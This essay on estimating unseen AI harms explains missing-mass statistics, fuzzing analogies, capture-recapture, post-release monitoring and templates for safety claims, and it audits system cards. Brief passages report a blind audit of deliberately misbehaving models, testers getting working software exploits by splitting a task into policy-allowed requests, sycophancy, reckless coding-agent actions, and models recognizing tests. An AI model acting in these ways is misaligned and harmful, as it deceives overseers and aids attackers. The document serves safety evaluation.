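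Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a blind test that shows the value of a catch-all label. They audited five models, three of which they had trained to misbehave. On its own, the automated auditor identified one of the three. Its notes on individual conversations almost always described the misbehaviour correctly, but this evidence was lost when it averaged its scores over thousands of conversations and wrote a summary. A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly, and found many of the telling examples using the catch-all label, a general score for bizarre behaviour. The case was easy because nobody had trained the models to hide their misbehaviour.

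### What the rare finds say about the unseen

Suppose the developer reviews 100,000 randomly chosen conversations in this way and groups the harmful ones by kind of harm. Some kinds turn up dozens of times, six turn up twice and 12 only once. The developer wants to know the missing mass, which here is the probability that a new conversation contains a kind of harm not found in the review.

To estimate it, imagine removing one conversation from the sample and asking whether its kind of harm appears anywhere in the other 99,999. It doesn't if the kind appeared only once. If the developer repeats this for every conversation, 12 of the 100,000 turn out to be new to the rest, so the next conversation should be new with a probability of about 12 in 100,000. In symbols, if $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $n$ is the sample size, then

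$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{100{,}000} = 0.012\%.$$

At 10 million conversations a day, that comes to 1,200 a day with a kind of harm that the review never saw.

The algebra confirms the thought experiment. If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$, a sample of $n$ conversations misses it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$ and shows it exactly once with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. The averages are therefore

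$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},$$

which are nearly equal when every $p_i$ is small. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) gives the version used here, which counts only "interesting" items (in this case, harms) but divides by the whole sample.

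The estimate is imprecise because it depends on so few finds. If $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice, the standard error is approximately $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, or 0.005 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 240 to 2,160 conversations a day. This approximation can fail when the counts are very small, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution if the samples are independent. For 100,000 conversations, the guarantee's 95% margin is 1.6 percentage points, which would allow as many as 160,000 unseen cases a day.

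*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can get within a chosen percentage of the missing mass for every possible distribution. Good–Turing does well when there is a long tail of ever rarer kinds and can fail when there isn't. Suppose that only one kind of harm remains unseen, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per conversation. A review of 100,000 conversations has a 37% chance of missing it. If the review also found no other kind exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate would be zero, even though the harm would occur about 100 times a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations.

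### Lessons from software testing

Software engineers faced a similar problem before people who test language models did. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to another program and checks for crashes. If it runs for a week without finding a crash, the engineers want to know how likely the next input is to cause one. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compared the fuzzer to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest, with each path through the program's code as a species.

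Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had followed 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had followed only 95 paths exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. Any undiscovered crash has to lie on an undiscovered path, so the chance that the next input will cause a new crash can be no higher than this. The fuzzer found no crashes in a week.

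The same data give a rough estimate of how many kinds of harm remain unseen. Böhme used an estimator from ecology that puts the number of unseen kinds at about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. For the invented review, this is $12^2/(2\times 6)$, or 12 more kinds of harm. Ecologists treat the result as a lower bound because a sample reveals little about species that are very unlikely to appear in it.

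Böhme's estimates were mostly accurate, but they failed to predict sudden jumps in the fuzzer's coverage. Ten minutes into one run, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer builds on its own discoveries and had just reached a new part of the program. A red team also builds on its own discoveries. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows that when a search adapts, the Good–Turing estimate describes only the current batch of samples, not everything still undiscovered. The developer should therefore apply the estimate to randomly drawn conversations and list the red team's finds separately.

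It is also unclear how well species estimators work in large programs, since nobody knows the true totals. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing them on artificial programs whose totals are known. Even less is known about how well they work for language models. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that published lists of model failures give the final number of kinds but not how that number grew as researchers examined more failures. The developer could plot that curve from the 100,000 reviewed conversations. If the number of kinds is still climbing steadily at the end, the search is far from finished.

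### Comparing two searches

Good–Turing needs a random sample, but the developer can also learn something from two red teams that work separately. Suppose one team finds 30 kinds of harm and the other finds 24, with 18 in common. The first team found 18 of the second team's 24, which suggests that it finds about 75% of all the kinds there are. If 30 is 75% of the total, the total is

$$\frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40.$$

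The teams found 36 kinds between them, so about four remain unseen. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture. They estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, the 95% interval for the total extends to about 45, which would leave about nine unseen.

The calculation assumes that the two teams find harms independently and that all harms are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold. If both teams consist of security engineers who type English into a chat window, they will tend to find and miss the same harms. Suppose there are 20 further kinds of harm that neither team would ever think of, such as emotional dependence that takes months to develop. These wouldn't change either team's results, so the estimate would still be 40 when the true total is 60.

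Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture–recapture by estimating how many actions an AI agent had taken, a total already known, from logs that had each lost some records. When the estimate compared activity logs with a record of what the agent had actually changed, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. With activity logs alone, it did so in only 10. In a simulation where the logs lost slightly more of the actions that could not appear in the record of changes, the intervals contained the true count 19% of the time, yet they were almost as narrow as before. The experiments used one artificial setup, but they suggest that the developer should compare a red team's findings with a very different source, such as user complaints, instead of hiring a second team much like the first.

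Mismatched descriptions cause the opposite error. If the teams use different words for the same harm and the developer fails to match three of the 18, the overlap shrinks to 15 and the estimate rises to 48. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that ecologists have the same problem when they identify animals from genetic samples. A misread sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which makes the population look too large.

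### What the estimates can't count

All these methods count only what the observer can recognize. In Böhme's example, a separate tool detected memory errors, and the guarantee didn't cover faults that the tool couldn't detect. A judge that reads one conversation at a time will never record the slight lean in the election answers, so the lean can't be counted among the kinds seen once, and the estimate leaves it out. A better judge could raise the estimated missing mass by finding new kinds that each appear only once.

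Like a violation rate, the estimates apply only to the distribution the developer sampled. An estimate made in March may be wrong in June if the developer has since given the model a browser.

The number of kinds depends on how finely reviewers divide the harms. If they split one kind of harm, seen ten times, into ten kinds seen once each, $f_1$ rises from 12 to 22 and the estimate nearly doubles, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The developer should set the grouping rules before counting.

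Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how much this choice matters. They extend the idea from situations that a sample has never shown to those it has shown too seldom. If $N_n(x)$ is the number of times situation $x$ appears in a sample of $n$, and $\tau$ is the least number of appearances that counts as adequate, then

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x)<\tau\}.$$

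One measure is the share of real use that falls in situations the test covers poorly. For an assistant, a situation might be a combination of language, subject and conversation length. The developer would have learned from a high value that the test had hardly any prompts in Portuguese.

Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of use falls in situations with fewer than five examples, both for wearable motion sensors and for hospital admissions. They take this match as a sign that the problem is general. But the hospital sample had only 275 admissions spread over many diagnoses, and they divided the sensor data more finely for this comparison than elsewhere in the paper. They also used observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to anything that never appeared. The 95% therefore covers only situations seen between one and four times, and excludes the unseen situations whose total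 probability Good–Turing estimates.

None of these figures measures severity. The 1,200 unseen cases a day might all be tactless condolence messages, or one of them might help someone poison a reservoir. Pal and colleagues offer a version that multiplies each situation's probability by a weight for its consequences. The developer has to choose these weights, and can't do so for a harm that nobody has yet imagined.

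### When the argument itself is wrong

Estimates of what remains unseen rest on a chain of reasoning that may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They had in mind claims about disasters with tiny probabilities, such as the physicists' argument that a new particle collider couldn't destroy the Earth. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

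$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

Suppose the developer argues that the chance of some catastrophic misuse is one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument fails, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does, then

$$P(X) = 0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0001.$$

The total risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. More testing that lowers the claimed risk to one in a billion would barely change the total.

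A flawed argument doesn't make the disaster likely, but it leaves the developer with whatever was reasonable to believe without it, so the second 1% matters as much as the first. Both numbers are hard to justify. To estimate the chance of error, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract scientific papers. An AI developer could look at its own record. If two of its last 20 releases had serious faults that its tests had not covered, 10% would be easier to defend than 1%.

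A second argument with an independent 1% chance of failing would reduce the chance that both fail to one in 10,000, and the formula would then give a total risk of about two in a million. But two arguments that use the same harm taxonomy would both fail if it left out the relevant harm, so the second would reduce the risk much less.

Nuclear risk estimates have the same gap. Analysts list events that could start a reactor accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, trace the sequences of failures that might follow, and add up their probabilities. The total leaves out every sequence that isn't on the list. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the resulting doubt "completeness uncertainty" and treats it separately from uncertainty about the numbers in the model and about whether the model describes the listed accidents correctly.

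An analyst may deliberately leave earthquakes out of a plant's risk assessment because another team is studying them, and can then add a rough upper limit for their contribution. A developer can do the same for known gaps, such as untested languages. No calculation can put a limit on unknown omissions. Engineers guard against these with safety margins and several layers of protection, so that the plant might survive an accident nobody foresaw.

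People can't always tell in advance which omissions matter. In 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which its operator had prepared for waves of less than six metres. The operator's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not acted on the result. OpenAI made a far less serious omission of the same type when it did not test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the issue.

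### Watching after release

Drug regulators assume that trials will miss some harms. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to a thousand of them could be harmed. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects, began in 1964 after the drug thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies.

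An AI developer can collect reports from users in the same way, but it can't calculate a rate of harm directly from them, because most people who come to harm never report it. Drug safety officers compare proportions instead. Suppose the assistant's new version draws 2,000 complaints, of which 40 (2%) are about advice to stop taking medicine. Earlier versions drew 50,000 complaints, of which 250 (0.5%) were about such advice. The new proportion is four times the old one. Officers commonly investigate when this ratio is at least two and there are at least three reports. A high ratio may still have an innocent explanation, such as a news story that prompted people to complain.

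Reports work best for unusual harms. Doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide partly because the birth defects it caused were otherwise so rare. They had much more trouble with the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks, because these are common among older patients anyway and a single case gave a doctor little reason to suspect the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale, when a randomized trial showed the increased risk. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is more like the Vioxx case, because people were lonely before chatbots existed and few lonely people will think to blame a chatbot.

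To find harms like this, the developer needs a comparison group, which it can get from a staged release by giving the new version to randomly chosen users and comparing them with the rest. Detecting a 10% increase in OpenAI's figure for possible heightened attachment, from 0.15% of weekly users to 0.165%, would take about 860,000 users in each group, by the same calculation as for comparing two versions of a model. No drug company could afford a trial that large, but the developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could run one as part of a normal release. The trial would also have to measure the right outcome, and OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o did not.

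A staged release also limits the damage from faults that show up quickly. If 1% of 10 million daily conversations go to the new version, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. A full release would produce about 100 cases a day. Someone still has to notice the case, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for ten weeks. A small release also can't reveal harms that depend on scale. For example, the magazines would probably have coped if only 1% of users had been able to write stories with AI.

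The developer can look for faults directly by running its judge, with the catch-all answer, on a random sample of each week's conversations and recalculating the missing mass. Developers first discover some new behaviours this way. According to Lim and Neo, developers' own monitoring uncovered the reckless actions by coding agents that recent system cards describe. But outsiders can't see these conversations, and nobody can use this method to monitor a model that people run on their own computers. Outsiders have to rely mainly on public incident databases, which record harms from many companies' products but can't be used to calculate a rate because they don't record how often people use those products.

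Monitoring protects people only if somebody acts on it, and a company that has just launched a product has strong reasons to wait for more evidence. The developer should therefore decide before release which results will lead it to withdraw the model. Suppose the old version averaged ten confirmed reports of serious harm a day, and the developer decides to withdraw the new one if it produces 20 or more in a day. If the true rate hasn't changed and the reports are independent, chance alone will trigger a withdrawal about once every 290 days. If the true rate doubles, the chance of reaching the limit is 53% on any given day and about 90% within the first three days. For the gravest harms, such as working instructions for a weapon, the limit might be a single confirmed case.

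The developer also needs a tested older version to go back to and a person with the authority to order the change. A developer can't withdraw published model weights, because other people already have copies, so nearly all of the search for untested harms has to happen before the weights are published.

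## Writing and checking a safety claim

By release day, the developer of the invented assistant has a count of violations, an upper bound, a list of gaps and a monitoring plan. Most customers will see only a sentence or two of this. In those sentences, the developer should make clear what the test measured and what the evidence does not cover.

### A template

Kaur proposes a 22-field template that a developer would fill in for each harm category before citing a clean result as evidence of safety. Many fields, such as the exact count, the sample size and the unit, need no new measurement. The developer has to decide others, such as the smallest difference the test should detect, before the test starts.

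The template has no field for the judge's accuracy or for harms that the test left out. Its formula for effective sample size uses the number of responses per prompt, so 100 requests with ten rewordings each, and one response to each rewording, would count as 1,000 independent trials. The developer should instead use the number of related prompts in each family, as Kaur does elsewhere in the paper.

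The shorter template below adds the missing fields. The entries assume that people read all 240 flagged responses and a random 760 of the others.

| Field | Entry for the invented assistant |
|---|---|
| System and settings | The model with its standard system prompt and default temperature, without the output filter |
| Test distribution | English requests for harmful help, 1,000 in each of 12 categories |
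| Unit | One response to one opening message |
| Count and sample size | 61 confirmed violations in 12,000 responses |
| Clustering | No shared templates or rewordings |
| Judge accuracy | Reviewers rejected 179 of 240 flags and found no violations in the 760 unflagged responses |
| Bound | At most 1.1% under the test distribution, with 95% confidence |
| Linking assumption | None, so the result is not a forecast of the rate in use |
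| Categories and channels left out | Harms outside the 12 categories, other languages, images, long conversations, tool use and aggregate effects |
| Evidence relied on for these | Open-ended red teaming, a staged release, and weekly reviews of random conversations with an estimate of the missing mass |

The 1.1% is the sum of two limits, each with a 2.5% chance of being too low. The 61 confirmed violations give a limit of 0.65%, and the 760 clean responses give a limit of 0.48% for violations the judge missed. The earlier figure of 0.89%, calculated from the same labels, is lower because it covered only the 12,000 responses in the test, not the whole distribution they were drawn from.

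### The same result, stated badly and properly

A press release might put it like this:

> In rigorous testing on 12,000 prompts, our assistant proved 99.5% safe across all major categories of harm.

The arithmetic is correct, since 61 violations in 12,000 responses is 0.5%. But the test counted breaches of a policy, and "safe" is a claim about harm. "All major categories" means the 12 that the developer chose. Most readers will also take 99.5% as the share of ordinary conversations that go well, which nobody measured. A proper version is longer:

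> We sent our model 12,000 single English messages asking for harmful help, 1,000 in each of 12 categories, with the output filter turned off. Reviewers confirmed that 61 responses (0.51%) broke our policy. Allowing for violations that our automated judge missed, we have 95% confidence that the average rate on requests like these is below 1.1%. We don't know the rate in everyday use. This test did not cover other languages, images, long conversations or actions taken with tools. For those we rely on open-ended red teaming before release and monitoring afterward, which can find problems but can't rule out others.

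If there is room for only one sentence, the developer can still write "Our model broke our policy in 61 of 12,000 single-message tests in English" and link to the rest.

Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" or a "sample proportion", because calling it a "probability" can lead readers to apply it outside the test. They also recommend recording the exact version of the judge and its instructions, since small changes to either can alter the verdicts. A developer can also tighten its wording after publication. Six days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded the section on limitations to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

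### What developers have disclosed

Kaur looked for these details in nine public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dating from 2023 to May 2025. Only one reported result, presumably the Claude 2 figure of 4 flagged prompts in 328, gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents described how closely related the trials were, which a reader needs to know to calculate a margin of error. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

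A reader can't interpret a violation rate, even one of 0%, without knowing how many prompts the developer tested. If no violations occur, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is 5.8% for 50 independent prompts and 0.006% for 50,000.

### Auditing a current system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, is a more recent example. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests and measured how often the response did not facilitate the harm. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the violation rates:

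| Model | Without a system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (± 0.73) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% (± 0.16) | 1.46% (± 0.14) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% (± 0.15) | 0.80% (± 0.07) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% (± 0.21) | 0.46% (± 0.07) |

The next table applies the template to the card's section on harmful requests. Anthropic refers readers to the Claude Opus 5 card for most of its method, so some of the missing details may be there.

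| Field | What the section gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System and settings | Thinking enabled, with and without a near-final system prompt, and without production safeguards such as real-time probes | Temperature |
| Test distribution | 16 policy areas and seven languages | The source of the prompts and the weight of each area and language |
| Unit | Prompts | Responses per prompt |
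| Count and sample size | Neither | Both |
| Clustering | Nothing | Whether the prompts in different languages are translations of each other |
| Judge accuracy | A note that the grading is deliberately strict | Who or what did the grading, and its error rates |
| Bound | A margin for each rate | The meaning of the margin |
| Linking assumption | None, and no forecast of the rate in use | Nothing, as long as nobody reads the rates as a forecast |
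| Categories and channels left out | Separate tests of long conversations | A list of harms outside the 16 areas |
| Evidence relied on for these | Policy experts' reading of transcripts | The number of transcripts they read |

The undefined margin makes it hard to infer how many responses each result is based on. If "±" marks a 95% interval and the prompts are independent, Fable 5.1's result without a system prompt comes from about 3,600 responses and Opus 5's from about 53,000. If it means one standard error, the numbers are about 950 and 14,000. Anthropic either tested the new model on far fewer responses or calculated its margin differently, and a reader can't tell which.

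Some comparisons hold under both readings. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's rate is 1.67 percentage points higher than Opus 5's, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero even if the margins are standard errors. With the system prompt, the order reverses. Fable 5.1 does better than Opus 5 by about one point and is nearly tied with Fable 5.

An average across areas can hide a high violation rate in one of them. Anthropic attributes most of the 1.67-point gap to requests about illegal substances. If the 16 areas have equal weight, Fable 5.1's violation rate in that area must be at least 13 points higher than Opus 5's. Many of the violating responses there refused the request and discouraged drug use but then gave practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. Another reasonable policy might allow some of them. Even the low average of 0.47% could, under the same weighting,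 mean a rate of 7.5% in one area and zero in the other 15.

The strongest claim that these figures support is roughly this:

Anthropic used its own set of single-message harmful requests, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages, to test Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic flagged 5.33% of the responses without a system prompt and 0.47% with a near-final claude.ai system prompt. Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5 without the system prompt and better with it. Both tests left out some production safeguards.

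Nobody can add a confidence level until Anthropic defines the margin. The figures also don't support a claim about any single area, everyday use or determined attackers.

The card rightly reports an unfavorable result beside the favorable one and explains the likely cause. It also reports how often the model refused harmless requests (0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it), which shows that Fable 5.1 didn't get its low violation rate by refusing everything. For a new test of influence operations, Anthropic discloses that it generated ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. Readers need this detail because a perfect score would give an upper bound of 1.9% on the violation rate if all 160 conversations were independent, but 17% if each scenario counted as one trial.

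Its account of outside testing of the model's cybersecurity safeguards includes the exact counts that Kaur rarely found. Gray Swan's automated attacker extracted useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and two of 100 dual-use queries, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. If each set of queries is a random sample of its kind, the 95% upper bounds on that attacker's success rates are 3.0% and 6.2%.

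The same account gives an example of harm that a violation rate can't measure. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known software flaws. In ten sessions, they split the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Every answer from Fable 5.1 complied with the policy. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, but the card doesn't report a test of that.

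Results for one channel or model don't carry over to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes the model's results on the standard safety tests as broadly comparable to Opus 5's. But when the models worked as agents without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. The audited figures also don't describe Fable 5.1's successor, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November.

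### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring such a template. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Under the code, evaluations must be sound within the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. They must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the company also explains its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, justifies the remaining risk with a safety margin, and describes the conditions that would invalidate that justification.

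These duties concern large-scale dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they usually wouldn't cover a violation rate for defamation. The code also doesn't prescribe a confidence interval, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, but it doesn't require a sample size, a margin of error or a list of untested harms.

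New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and requires annual independent audits from 2028. Neither law's main requirements include reporting uncertainty or coverage. But a developer that wrote the template into its safety framework would have to follow it if auditors check developers against their own frameworks.

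### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the whole argument for releasing a model, and a violation rate is only one part of it. The developer states a top-level claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. For the invented assistant, the top claim might be that a staged release is unlikely to cause serious harm. The test addresses one supporting claim, that the model rarely breaks the policy on the listed requests. Another supporting claim, that the developer would notice an untested harm early enough to withdraw the model, depends on monitoring and on someone having the authority to act.

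Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses this structure for the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. One of the argument's eight numbered claims is that a severe, pervasive and undetected fault of this kind is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Individually, each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

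Combining weaker arguments into a stronger one is legitimate if they can't all fail for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists for its case is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. That could weaken the evidence from both tests of current models and experience with earlier ones. Another of the case's numbered claims is that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient, which gives critics a specific statement about coverage to dispute.

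New evidence can change a safety conclusion. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" because incidents during its cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

Kaur suggests checking such arguments against a ceiling for each piece of evidence, which is the most that one result could change the odds within a given testing budget. Rescoring the results cannot raise this ceiling. When 520 clean responses are used to choose between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ceiling is a factor of about 1.3. If a safety case raised confidence by more than its evidence allowed, the rest of the increase would have to come from the developer's prior beliefs. Kaur has not worked out how to combine ceilings for different kinds of evidence and isn't confident that the idea will work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with judgement.

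### Whether numbers lend false authority

The main objection to this approach is that a precise number can make a weak argument look strong. People will repeat the invented assistant's 1.1% without its conditions, and the work behind it may distract from the long conversations that nobody tested. Yu and colleagues warn that good benchmark scores can create a false sense of security. They found that 94% of the benchmarks they reviewed included an acknowledgment of uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer, which is easy to skip. They also show that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk once an analyst accounts for how often the relevant prompts occur in real use.

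This is a good reason not to publish a rate on its own, but omitting it would not help. "Extensively tested" sounds at least as reassuring as "below 1.1%", and nobody can check it. From the published margins for Fable 5.1, a reader could work out that the sample sizes or methods must have differed between models. A statement that the model "performed comparably" would have hidden this.

The reply depends on someone having the access and the incentive to check. Kaur therefore proposes that developers register their harm categories, sampling plan and decision rule before deciding on release, and that independent evaluators judge whether the test can support the intended claim. A company can do part of this itself, as OpenAI does when it registers forecasts and compares them with what happens after release.

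The developer should also not invent numbers for evidence that isn't quantitative. If the case for the assistant's safety in long conversations rests on the opinion of three clinicians who read 50 transcripts, the developer should say exactly that. If that opinion is the weakest part of the case for release, the developer should put it in the first paragraph of the announcement, before the 1.1% figure.
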